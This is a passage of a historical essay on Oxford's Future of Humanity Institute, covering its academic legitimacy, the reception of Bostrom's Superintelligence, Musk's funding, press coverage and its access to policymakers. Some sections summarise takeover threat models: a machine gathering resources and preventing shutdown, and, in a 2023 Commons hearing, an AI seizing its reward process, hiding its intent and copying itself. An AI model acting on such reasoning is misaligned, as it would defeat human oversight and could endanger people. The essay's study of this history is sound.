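Academic legibility is the degree to which work takes forms that other academics recognise and reward. Sandberg writes that members felt "strongly constrained" to produce legible papers and sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around them. By 2011, the institute's most-cited article was a survey of the methods, ethics and regulation of cognitive enhancement. Around then the institute was winding down that research because its members had concluded that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes.

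Sandberg quotes an online comment from someone at the institute, who explained that a lack of unrestricted money forced it to seek academic grants and do less relevant work as a result. The commenter worried that private donors, who might have relieved the shortage, would see this work as a reason not to give.

The need to fit in also affected how the institute described itself. On its first website, in October 2005, it said it would study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition". Three years later its stated mission was to bring "excellent scholarship" to bear on big-picture questions, a version that Sandberg calls blander. Some in Oxford rewarded the institute's researchers for papers, while the Martin School, under its director Ian Goldin, was asking its institutes how their research could change the world.

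It is hard to say how much all this held back their work, because nobody knows what the same people would have written with unrestricted money in 2006. Some of the work they did for the sake of legibility was good. The enhancement research also trained them to write for sceptical reviewers, which must have been useful when they turned to stranger topics.

Bostrom gave a more cheerful account of the bargain in a 2018 poem, "FHI at Oxford". He begins by complaining about the university's thousand meetings and thousand rules, but finds that such an inefficient place has corners where odd things can grow. He portrays the institute as a don by day and a superhero by night, and asks why it should not live in Oxford, where "our spandex costumes / blend in with the scholarly gowns". Here Oxford helps eccentrics by tolerating them and protecting them from ridicule, which is different from lending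 them prestige. Bostrom wrote the poem when the institute was at its height, before the worst of its quarrel with the Faculty.

### The 2008 conference and Yudkowsky's way in

From 17 to 20 July 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, a broader category than existential risk. It defined these as risks of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, and gave the Black Death, the Spanish flu and the two world wars as past examples. Historians, epidemiologists and arms-control experts already studied such events. A conference on this broader subject could include artificial intelligence as one topic among many, and people could attend without accepting that machines might end human history.

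The speakers and guests included people from well outside philosophy, such as Joseph Cirincione, the president of a foundation that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Sir Crispin Tickell, who ran a policy programme at the Martin School. Martin also attended. The organisers asked participants to estimate the chances of various disasters before 2100 and published the results as the institute's first research report. The survey was informal, and the participants were probably more worried about catastrophe than other experts, since they had chosen to attend a conference on it.

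Oxford University Press published the accompanying book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in the same year. Bostrom edited it with Milan Ćirković, a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, and the astronomer Martin Rees wrote the foreword. Its chapters covered natural disasters, nuclear war, biological weapons, climate change, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse. The *Global Catastrophic Risks* page on the institute's conference website quoted a comment from *Nature* that the book was a mine of "peer-reviewed information". Readers who trusted Oxford University Press, *Nature* or Rees had a reason to take the whole book seriously, including chapters that none of them had specifically praised.

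Yudkowsky benefited from this more than anyone. In 2006 he had readers online but no degree or university post. That November he was among the first contributors to *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality that the institute supported. He spoke at the 2008 conference, and the Oxford volume included two chapters by him, one on the biases that distort thinking about catastrophe and one on AI as a source of both danger and help. He and Bostrom then wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Ough sees their co-authorship as a symbol of Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas arriving in academia.

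At each step, someone with academic standing lent Yudkowsky credibility. The organisers gave him a platform, the editors vouched for his chapters, and Bostrom co-wrote with him. An academic who wanted to discuss his argument about AI could now cite a book from a university press instead of a website. The Oxford connection gave him a hearing among people who would not have read a blog. But he never held a university post, and most of his influence came through his own essays, many of them on *Overcoming Bias* and its offshoot *LessWrong*, where readers did not need an Oxford imprint to persuade them.

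Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been corresponding since their Extropian days, so Bostrom's endorsement did not independently confirm Yudkowsky's views. Bostrom also sat on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute, through which Yudkowsky worked on AI. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, which Oxford submitted to the national assessment of university research, listed the board seat among the ways Bostrom had put his ideas to practical use. The submission appeared under the heading of philosophy, so the university's philosophers were citing Bostrom's ties to an outside group as evidence of their own public value.

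### Was the institute a vehicle for transhumanism?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives a critical account of this history in *Effective Altruism* (2023). She argues that transhumanists set out in the late 1990s to make their movement respectable. In her account, they saw that the Extropians' hostility to government and unqualified enthusiasm for technology put people off, so they founded more sober organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute. They also stopped promising a wonderful future and began to warn that AI and biotechnology might destroy humanity unless the right people developed them safely. Gleiberman calls this inoculation, because a movement that admits the dangers of a technology is harder to accuse of recklessness, even if it still wants the technology. She says effective altruism later served as a "Trojan horse" that carried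 the same programme into philanthropy and government.

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023) supports the early part of the argument with two documents. In a 2002 strategy paper, the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to accept regulation and to stress safety and fair access. In a 2004 interview, Bostrom spoke of turning transhumanism into "a more academically respectable and intellectually serious inquiry".

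These documents show that Bostrom wanted academic respect for transhumanism a year before the institute opened, and this wish probably played some part in its founding. But both documents predate the institute, and nothing Gleiberman quotes from them mentions a plan for a centre at Oxford. Nor are they evidence of the motives of Martin, who paid for the institute, or of the university, which agreed to house it. Gleiberman's wider evidence includes 4,836 online texts selected from a collection of more than 12,000, but most of these date from 2006 or later. Gleiberman also chose not to interview members of the movement, reasoning that they would be less candid with a researcher than with one another.

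The institute's early record fits part of the thesis, since it hired Sandberg from the same transhumanist circle as Bostrom and at first worked heavily on enhancement. The record fits the idea of a disguise less well. In 2005 Bostrom published papers called "Transhumanist Values" and "A History of Transhumanist Thought", which were hardly attempts to hide the connection. If the warnings about catastrophe had been a respectable cover for enhancement, one would also expect the institute to have used them to win academic support. Instead, the enhancement research attracted EU money and citations, while extinction was an eccentric interest that members pursued in the time left over. They dropped most of the enhancement work once they were free to choose.

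Gleiberman's argument about the ideas themselves is stronger. Because Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes lost potential, a permanent failure to develop advanced technology counts as an existential catastrophe. Gleiberman quotes a 2015 interview in which Bostrom said that it would be "a huge tragedy" if machine intelligence were never developed. People who do not share this view of a good future have a reason to reject that part of the definition, but they can still accept the part about extinction, which has other roots in philosophy. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher in whose house Bostrom and Sandberg lodged in 2006, had argued in 1984, without relying on transhumanism, that a war that killed everybody would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people.

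A defender of the institute can also point out that people who want to establish a new subject commonly look for a university home, because universities offer colleagues, students and some protection from fashion. Wanting academic respect is a sinister motive only if the work doesn't deserve it. Donors had already helped Oxford provide a home for other subjects. The Independent's report on Martin's gift mentioned the £10 million that Stephanie Shirley gave for the Oxford Internet Institute in 2001.

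Oxford defended the work on the grounds that it had passed peer review. It told the national assessors that the quality of five publications was evident from where each had appeared, and that one of them, on how the survival of observers hides past catastrophes, had won a journal's prize for the best paper of the year. The university was arguing for its own research, and it inferred the work's merit from the reputation of the outlets. But reviewers with no tie to the institute did accept these papers, which a purely promotional organisation would have struggled to achieve.

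A paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg in the *Journal of Risk Research* is a good example of what the reviewers were approving. It deals with calculations that put the chance of some disaster, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, at almost nothing. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the calculation is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

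Suppose that physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, that there is one chance in a thousand that they have made a serious mistake, and that the risk would be one in ten thousand if they had. The second term is then one in ten million, so the overall risk is about a hundred times what the physicists calculated, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. (These figures are only illustrative.)

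A reviewer can check this reasoning without having a view about superintelligence or the future of the species. The same is true of the reversal test and much else that the institute published in good journals before 2014. Peer review is therefore a fair answer to the charge that the institute was only a front. It gave much less support to the claim that machines might soon endanger humanity, because few of the reviewers had needed to consider that claim.

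## Superintelligence and the press

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks of every kind. According to Raffi Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), the chapter on AI kept growing until Bostrom pasted it into a new file and made it the whole book. Sandberg adds that the institute gave an early manuscript to people attending its January 2011 AI conference, and that a study group discussed the work as it progressed. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller.

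Bostrom argues in the book that machines may one day surpass people at almost every intellectual task, and that a machine able to improve its own design might do so very quickly. Great intelligence alone would not give a machine humane goals. It could skillfully pursue an aim as pointless as making paperclips, and almost any aim would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Such a machine could destroy humanity without malice, much as people destroy ants. Bostrom worries that learning to control a superintelligence will take longer than building one, and concludes that work on control should start early.

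Oxford University Press belongs to the university where Bostrom worked and had already published two collections he co-edited, so its imprint and his post were not independent endorsements of *Superintelligence*. The praise that made the book famous came from outside Oxford. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it and told an audience in China that he could not understand people who saw no problem with AI. Ough quotes Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator and later led OpenAI, calling the book "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI.

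Musk, Gates and Altman knew the technology business well, but none of them was an AI researcher. Many prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". The textbook author Stuart Russell was an exception, and said that as far as he knew nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described weren't real. Khatchadourian noted that the argument was taking place on blogs and in the popular press, outside peer-reviewed journals. The book therefore reached the public before specialists had agreed on its merits.

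### Where Musk's money went

Musk also gave money, though not directly to Bostrom. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which produced an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". FLI's announcement *$11M AI safety research program launched* credits the many AI researchers who signed the letter with moving Musk to commit $10 million, which FLI was to distribute through a worldwide competition.

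Open Philanthropy then joined as a second funder, adding $1,186,000. It explains that the first round could use only $6 million of Musk's money, spread evenly over three years, and that good proposals would otherwise have been turned down. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the awards.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Musk's commitment to FLI | $10,000,000 |
| Part available for the first round | $6,000,000 |
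| Open Philanthropy's addition | $1,186,000 |
| Awards to 37 teams | about $7,100,000 |
| Award for a research centre under Bostrom | $1,500,000 |
| Awards to Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt | $346,882 |

Evans and Cotton-Barratt both worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, although the list places Cotton-Barratt at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared the institute's offices. The three men's awards total $1,846,882, which matches Sandberg's figure of $1.8 million for the institute's winnings.

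Reporters disagreed about the source of the centre's $1.5 million. Khatchadourian wrote that it came from Musk, while CIO's *Future of Life* (2015) credited Open Philanthropy. CIO's account cannot be entirely right, because Open Philanthropy contributed less than $1.5 million to the whole round. At least $314,000 of the centre's money must have come from Musk. If FLI drew on the two gifts in proportion to their size, Musk paid about $1.25 million.

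The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a grant of £1 million (about $1.5 million) that Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Musk probably paid for most of the grant, but the money came through the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

The competition drew nearly 300 applicants, and a panel reviewed them, so the award was some evidence that people outside the institute valued its plans. That evidence is weaker because, as Khatchadourian reports, the institute was helping to evaluate proposals. He does not explain how the organisers kept this work separate from its own application.

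The university's announcement put Musk's name at the start of the headline and mentioned that he and Gates had both endorsed Bostrom's book. In 2015 Oxford was using a businessman's fame to promote its philosophers, though one might expect the reverse. The connection later became a liability, and Ough calls Musk's enthusiasm a "reputational hazard" for the institute. The institute could do little about this because it could not control what Musk did next or what people came to think of him.

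### The *New Yorker* profile

The opening sentence of Khatchadourian's profile, published on 23 November 2015, introduces Bostrom as a philosopher "who holds an appointment at Oxford" and *Superintelligence* as a "dense meditation" that had unexpectedly sold well. The affiliation gives readers an early reason to take a strange book seriously.

The rest of the article is much less deferential. Khatchadourian watches Bostrom blend a vegetable drink to replace lunch, and notices an ankle band engraved with contact details for Alcor, the Arizona facility that is to freeze his body when he dies. The profile traces his ideas to transhumanist mailing lists, part of what it calls a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem". Khatchadourian did not think the book was meant to be deeply original. He credited Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy, a method philosophers use at many universities,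 to a disorderly set of ideas from the edges of academia.

Bostrom explained the subject's poor standing by telling Khatchadourian that it had "been occupied by cranks" and that academics avoided it because they did not want to be mistaken for them. If he was right, an Oxford position was useful mainly as a sign that its holder wasn't a crank. One blog post about the profile, Afflictor's *Courage And Spiritual Nobility Are No Match For Machines*, treats it that way, contrasting "a crank screaming of catastrophes" with "the Oxford academic", who is also screaming of catastrophes but is a rigorous researcher.

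By 2015 Oxford was no longer the only source of respectability for Bostrom's ideas. Khatchadourian writes that newer institutes were giving them an "additional gloss", and that the people speaking up were no longer just former Extropians. His example of someone "credentialled" is Martin Rees, the Cambridge astrophysicist who wrote the foreword to Bostrom's 2008 collection.

### Professors and boffins

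British tabloids used the affiliation more bluntly. Sandberg collected four headlines in a footnote to the institute's final report, mostly for amusement. Three of them use "boffin", a respectful but slightly mocking British slang word for a scientist or technical expert.

The *Express* reported an "Oxford boffin" as saying that AI "could spell end of species", and *The Sun* reported an "Oxford prof" as warning that rogue robots posed a "greater risk than Covid-19". Both headlines give the university instead of the person's name, so readers learn that somebody at Oxford is worried but not who it is or what they study. The wording also lets a newspaper print an alarming claim without vouching for it, because the news is that an academic made it.

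*The Sun* also reported that "robotic aliens are in hibernation", according to "boffins". The headline does not mention Oxford, though the article's web address does. This story was about a far more speculative idea than the danger of AI, but the researchers got much the same label. Anyone who relied on the label could not tell which of the institute's claims had better support. The fourth headline, from the *Telegraph*, was "Wanted: three boffins to save the world from the 'AI apocalypse'". It does not mention Oxford either, and "boffins" mainly makes the job sound funny.

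More sober reports linked the university to a named person. In July 2015 both CIO and a news story that the university reposted as *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (Oxford Martin School) quoted "Oxford University's Nick Bostrom" on the dangers of unregulated technology. Both also said that Oxford would help to run the new research centre, so attentive readers could infer from the label that he had an interest in the grant as well as some authority on the subject. By January 2021 the Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom* opened by calling him a philosopher "at the University of Oxford", by then the standard way to identify him.

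These examples show how reporters used the Oxford label, but not how often, and Sandberg chose his because they were funny. Reporters also name a professor's university out of habit, whatever the subject. A fair test would compare how newspapers treated the same claim from people with and without a famous university, but the headlines include no such case.

Sandberg says that the institute never had trouble interesting the public, and often worried about getting too much coverage. Interviews took time and attention, and could set off "cascades of misunderstanding". One misunderstood result he cites is an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, from a programme connected with the institute, that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation. eTeknix's *Musk Donates $7 Million to Future of Life Institute* wrongly describes the roughly $7 million in grants that FLI was giving to research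 teams in 2015 as a second gift from Musk to FLI.

Press interviews took up a lot of Bostrom's time. Oxford's directory of experts, in its entry *Professor Nick Bostrom* (University of Oxford), credits him with more than 500. If each took two hours including preparation, the total was about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. But the Future of Humanity Institute also sought publicity. It announced the *New Yorker* profile on its website, and Sandberg admits that some members were keen on outreach and saw it as a duty. The institute could not choose which parts of its work the newspapers would pick up.

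### Other reasons for the attention

The institute had been at Oxford since 2005, so the affiliation alone cannot explain why the press became so interested around 2014. Bostrom spoke of "all these long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention". The affiliation may have helped, but only after something else had changed.

The most obvious change was in AI itself. In 2009 a group of leading researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of their work, and most were sceptical that machines might rapidly improve themselves. Bart Selman, who helped organise the panel, remembered the mood as "it's all academic". By the Puerto Rico conference six years later, many researchers were willing to sign a letter calling for work on safety. In the years between, deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data, had produced results that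 surprised the field. Google's system labelled photographs in a standard test with an error rate of 4.8 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for humans. The British company DeepMind had built a program that taught itself to play Atari games, and Google had bought the company, reportedly for half a billion dollars.

Progress in AI best explains the timing. It also affected people who had no particular reason to defer to an Oxford philosopher, including the AI researchers who signed the letter. Bostrom may have influenced some of them, since his manuscript had been circulating for years and he spoke in Puerto Rico. But he had been making similar arguments before deep learning took off, with much less effect.

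Famous supporters did much to widen the audience. Fortune (2015) opened its report on the grants by asking what Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had in common. Business Insider also focused on Musk in its headline, *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help*. Hawking had his own academic prestige from physics and Cambridge, so any readers impressed by a scholar's name may have been responding to his rather than Bostrom's. FLI, which had Hawking as an adviser and Musk as a donor, counted more than 1,000 articles in 2015 that featured it or its members. It had ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but none of Oxford's standing. Some of those articles must also have mentioned Bostrom, but given how many there were, other people could probably attract reporters to the subject too.

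Bostrom's storytelling also helped, and Ough gives it part of the credit for the success of *Superintelligence*. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a protector and go looking for an egg before working out how to tame an owl. Bostrom had already introduced his example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips in 2003. A journalist can retell either story in a sentence, and a reader can remember it without knowing where the author works.

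No one can separate these causes cleanly, because they reinforced one another. Musk's praise sold books, for instance, and the book gave reporters a reason to write about Musk's fears. Oxford's distinct contribution was probably to make Bostrom easy to quote. A reporter who wanted Musk's worries explained could call a professor with a bestseller and a university press office.

### Yudkowsky without a university

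Eliezer Yudkowsky seems a natural comparison because he made similar arguments before 2014 and never held a university post. Khatchadourian's profile does not name him, although he had contributed to Bostrom's 2008 collection and had since written with Bostrom. It mentions him only as the "primary founder" of the Singularity Institute, a former Extropian who had published a stream of writing on the dangers of AI.

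Journalists who wrote about Yudkowsky and his followers, who call themselves rationalists, often had to address whether their subjects were cranks. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes Tom Chivers's attempt, in *The AI Does Not Hate You*, to work out how seriously to take the rationalists. Aaronson mentions the possibility that they are "just an unusually nerdy doomsday cult". Bostrom's Oxford post did not fully protect him from the same suspicion. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, told Khatchadourian that the fear of superintelligence was "really about religion".

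The gap in press coverage between Bostrom and Yudkowsky may partly reflect Bostrom's Oxford affiliation, but any of several other differences between them could also account for some of it. Bostrom had a doctorate, publications in leading philosophy journals and an academic publisher. He also wrote more cautiously, admitting in *Superintelligence* that many of its points were "probably wrong". Yudkowsky did much of his early writing when AI was making little visible progress, while Bostrom's book came out just as deep learning was making headlines.

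The comparison shows that the argument could exist for years without reaching a mass audience, so its content alone does not explain why it reached one in 2014. It also shows that a university post was not essential for getting funding. Yudkowsky's organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), won awards of $250,000 and $49,310 in the 2015 competition. These were far smaller than Bostrom's, but they funded individual projects rather than a centre.

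Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached the mainstream press without help from a university. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer wished the book had had a better editor, but examined its case premise by premise and agreed that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky may still have benefited indirectly from Oxford's name, because the book appeared after a decade in which Bostrom and others had made the subject more respectable.

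### The idea that eats smart people

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski thought prestige had helped a bad argument to spread. He made the case in a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People" at a web conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, and published the text as *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). The website Boing Boing (2016) summarised it approvingly that December, and was still recommending it almost ten years later in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

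Cegłowski disputes Bostrom's premises. He doubts, for example, that greater intelligence brings the power to control others, and points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. But he thinks people should be wary of the argument even if they cannot answer it. He imagines visitors in robes who come to the door and make a watertight case that a UFO is about to arrive. On what Cegłowski calls the inside view, a listener who finds no flaw should believe them, but on the outside view, their robes and the remote compound where they live are good reasons not to.

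Cegłowski found believers in superintelligence harder to dismiss than people in robes because many of them are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue almost anyone. He suspected that clever people were especially vulnerable to the idea and especially good at spreading it. His talk never mentions Oxford. The prestige of brilliant scientists, billionaires and the people who run the technology industry worries him, which fits the evidence that these figures did more than the university to spread the book's message.

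Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argues that an AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could hire somebody online to put it there. On the outside view, MIRI grants that a crankish appearance is some evidence against an idea, but holds that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once a listener has judged the reasons, it should matter little whether the speaker looked like a crank or a professor. By that principle, neither Bostrom's Oxford post nor Musk's enthusiasm determines whether Bostrom's argument is sound.

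The principle holds only for listeners who can judge the reasons well. Cegłowski admits that he cannot always do so, and calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person". The difference can be put in numbers. Being persuaded by an argument should change a listener's odds that it is sound by this factor:

$$\frac{P(\text{persuaded}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{persuaded}\mid\text{unsound})}$$

Suppose that two people each initially give an argument a 10 per cent chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 9. A discerning listener accepts 90 per cent of sound arguments and 10 per cent of unsound ones, so being persuaded should multiply those odds by 9 and raise the listener's confidence to 50 per cent. A persuadable listener accepts 90 per cent of sound arguments but also 80 per cent of unsound ones, so being persuaded should multiply the odds by only 1.125 and raise confidence to 11 per cent.

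The best version of Cegłowski's case is that a brilliant advocate can make unsound arguments more convincing, so being convinced by one is weaker evidence that the argument is sound. This gives most listeners a reason to be cautious, but it is not evidence that Bostrom was wrong, because brilliant people also defend sound arguments. A listener who cannot judge the reasoning must rely on other evidence, such as experiments.

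Cegłowski compared the study of AI risk to string theory, as something "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That objection is weaker now, because researchers can test how AI systems pursue goals and whether they deceive people. Ough credits the institute's staff with some of the first empirical work on alignment.

MIRI, too, relied on more than argument. It said that appearances count only up to a point, but added that they looked "pretty good" and listed ten eminent researchers in a footnote. They came from universities such as Berkeley, Cornell and Toronto, and from companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. None was a philosopher or was listed under Oxford.

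## Access to Parliament, the United Nations and Downing Street

In the institute's final report, Sandberg lists eight staff members who were invited to speak to the UK Parliament. He adds that Bostrom addressed the United Nations, that Toby Ord advised its Secretary-General's office, and that a British prime minister quoted Ord's book. Allan Dafoe, whose team later became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, spoke to a sub-committee of the European Parliament.

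"Policy influence" can mean at least four things: officials may invite someone to speak or write for them, cite that person, word a report, speech or law differently because of the advice, or make a different decision because of it. Witness lists and footnotes are enough to prove the first two. Showing that someone shaped a text requires an earlier draft, or a distinctive proposal that appears in the final version. Showing that someone changed a decision requires some idea of what the government would otherwise have done, which official documents rarely give.

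The scale can underrate quiet advisers. Sandberg mentions junior researchers seconded to government, who can draft a paragraph without credit. But an institute's belief in its own influence is weak evidence of it, so each episode below gets only the level that the evidence supports.

### A chapter in a government report

In November 2014 Sir Mark Walport, the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser, released his first annual report, on innovation and risk, in two volumes. *Innovation* (Walport and Craig, 2014) gave Walport's own conclusions. The companion volume of evidence, also titled *Innovation* (Government Office for Science, 2014), contained chapters and case studies by unpaid outside contributors. Its tenth chapter, *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), dealt with AI, biotechnology and geoengineering.

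The Future of Humanity Institute announced that the adviser's report "has included a chapter on existential risk". This was true, but the evidence volume carried a notice that its contents were not the policy of any government. In his own report, Walport was less receptive to such arguments. The Royal Society of Biology's *Innovation and GM* (2014) quotes his advice to "be careful of the 'Pandora's box' argument", meaning the claim that a new technology might set off unforeseen events that threaten the human race. He wanted people to be specific about how they would use a technology. Beckstead and Ord did discuss particular technologies, so he may not have had them in mind, but he did not adopt existential risk as a theme. The chapter shows only that they were invited to contribute. Writers on existential risk have nevertheless counted it among the field's early steps in policy.

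The chapter's heading gives both men's affiliation as the University of Oxford, without naming the institute. The university also offered practical help, since the Oxford Martin School (2014) publicised the report as drawing on its own expertise, and Sandberg recalls that the School was happy to support its researchers' policy work. Nobody has published an account of who first suggested the two philosophers to Walport's office.

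### Bostrom at the United Nations

According to Sandberg, Bostrom was invited "to address the UN 70th General Assembly". *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), by the UN's research institute on crime and justice (UNICRI), shows that the occasion was a side event at the New York headquarters, not a meeting of the full Assembly. UNICRI and Georgia's mission to the UN held the event on 7 October 2015, and 130 people from more than 65 countries attended. Its main subject was how countries prepare for accidents and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Georgia had been the first country to adopt a national action plan with UNICRI's support and wanted to help others write theirs.

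AI came up in a briefing within this event, and a recording posted by Tegmark (2015) in *AI safety at the United Nations* includes talks by him and Bostrom. UNICRI was interested partly because terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver dangerous materials. Bostrom took a longer view, telling the delegates that "all the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category", meaning that people cause them (Oxford Martin School, *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting*, 2015).

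Reports from the time described the meeting more carefully than the 2024 report did. The School called it a "special side event", and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote only that Bostrom had spoken at UN headquarters. Gizmodo Australia got the date wrong by a week, but it too described a meeting arranged by Georgia and UNICRI. The General Assembly was in session that autumn, which probably explains why the institute later described a side event as an address to the Assembly.

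Bostrom gave this talk by invitation too. UNICRI's record does not name him, and its programme on AI and robotics already existed, so his talk cannot have caused it. His Oxford affiliation does not explain the invitation very well, because Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who represented the Future of Life Institute, was also invited. *Superintelligence* had been out for a year by then.

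### *The Precipice* and the prime minister

Ord's *The Precipice* was easier for officials to use than Bostrom's book. Ord gave a rough probability for each danger he discussed, which let readers compare them. He put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. His figures were one in ten for AI that does not share human goals, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These were Ord's own judgements, but they gave governments a starting point. He also listed policy recommendations, including an increase in the yearly budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, from $1.4 million to $80 million, in line with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A minister could support that increase without holding any opinion on superintelligence or the moral weight of future generations.

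The timing also helped. The institute held its launch event on 6 March 2020, two weeks before the UK went into lockdown, and Sandberg credits the pandemic with making global risks far more salient to decision-makers. The institute's researchers also set up a forecasting project that supplied analysis to officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Immediately useful work like this earns what Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy, whichever university it comes from.

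According to Sandberg, the UN Secretary-General's staff took advice from Ord about existential risk and the interests of future generations, and Ord also contributed to the 2020 edition of the UN's *Human Development Report*. This account is evidence of access, but it comes from Ord's own institute. In September 2021, the Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda* proposed a special envoy for future generations, which Ord would have welcomed. But an earlier Secretary-General had discussed a similar post in 2013, so the proposal does not show that Ord influenced the report.

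Boris Johnson's speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2021 is a much clearer case. Johnson compared humanity to a 16-year-old who has learned how to unlock the drinks cabinet, then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as writing that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Johnson gave the delegates a reason to care what Ord thought by introducing him as an Oxford philosopher.

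But Johnson's speech was about climate change, and he gave it a few weeks before the UK hosted a climate summit in Glasgow. He used Ord's image from *The Precipice* to argue for action on climate change, which Ord had rated a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Johnson was also already interested in AI before the book came out, and had warned the same assembly about it in 2019.

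### *Future Proof*

*Future Proof*, which Ord and Angus Mercer wrote with Sophie Dannreuther and others in 2021, was addressed directly to the British government. Mercer ran its publisher, a think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and had earlier been a policy adviser in a cabinet minister's office. The report made recommendations on biosecurity, AI, the government's management of risk, and funding for research on extreme risks, and presented them partly as a way for the UK to keep pace with the United States.

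The biographical notes give Ord's Oxford post and list the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office among the bodies he had advised. The pandemic gave Ord and Mercer an audience. Ord brought his Oxford affiliation and a well-known book, while Mercer knew how a minister's office works. Mercer's experience may have been more useful for a document full of specific requests to departments.

Sandberg says that the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned *Future Proof* favourably in a speech, which counts as a citation. The report's influence on later reforms is harder to establish. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee called for a government chief risk officer, and a year later the government published a resilience framework that created the post of head of resilience. Both steps were in the spirit of the report, but the country had prepared badly for the pandemic and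 many people were asking for better planning. *Future Proof* may have shaped some of the wording, or possibly done more, but the same reforms could easily have happened without it.

### Two witnesses in January 2023

The best-documented episode is a hearing of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a group of MPs who examine the government's work on science. The committee opened an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was famous by the first public session, on 25 January 2023, and the chair, Greg Clark, began by reading out three questions it had generated for the inquiry. He remarked on how closely they resembled the committee's own.

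The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) is a transcript that includes Clark's introductions of the first two witnesses. He introduced Michael Osborne (who also uses the first name Maike) as a professor of machine learning at Oxford, the director of a doctoral training centre and the co-founder of an AI company, Mind Foundry. He introduced Michael Cohen as a researcher in engineering science at Oxford. Sandberg counts both among the institute's staff, but neither Clark nor the witness list mentioned the institute, so the two appeared before the MPs as Oxford engineers. They had also submitted written evidence, as anyone may, and the MPs asked about its discussion of existential risk, among other things.

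The first half of the session was mostly about definitions, bias, jobs and the benefits of AI. At the 28th of 54 questions, Tracey Crouch asked Cohen about the risks to people who use AI or encounter it in everyday life. Cohen replied that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk, which was that "it could kill everyone".

He explained this by comparing AI to animals. A trainer can teach a dog with treats, but a dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer has to do what the trainer wants. A bear in the woods would probably take the treats by force. Developers train AI in a broadly similar way, by giving it positive feedback for the behaviour they want. A system much cleverer than people could get more of that feedback by seizing control of the process that supplies it. It would then put as much energy as it could into keeping control, leaving none for humans.

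Cohen thought this applied only to some AI. A system that only makes predictions has no such plan to carry out, and one trained to imitate people should be no more likely to take over the world than the people it imitates. He therefore proposed restricting only systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. This would also mean lawmakers didn't have to define AI, which Osborne had said nobody could do to everyone's satisfaction.

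Some MPs were unconvinced. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people could not "just pull the plug". Cohen answered that a clever machine would avoid raising the alarm while people could still switch it off, and might copy itself to another computer. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and moved on. Aaron Bell compared the worry to the fear that CERN's particle accelerator would end the universe, the kind of case that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had written about. Cohen said that academics had looked more closely at both worries, and that only the one about AI had survived that scrutiny.

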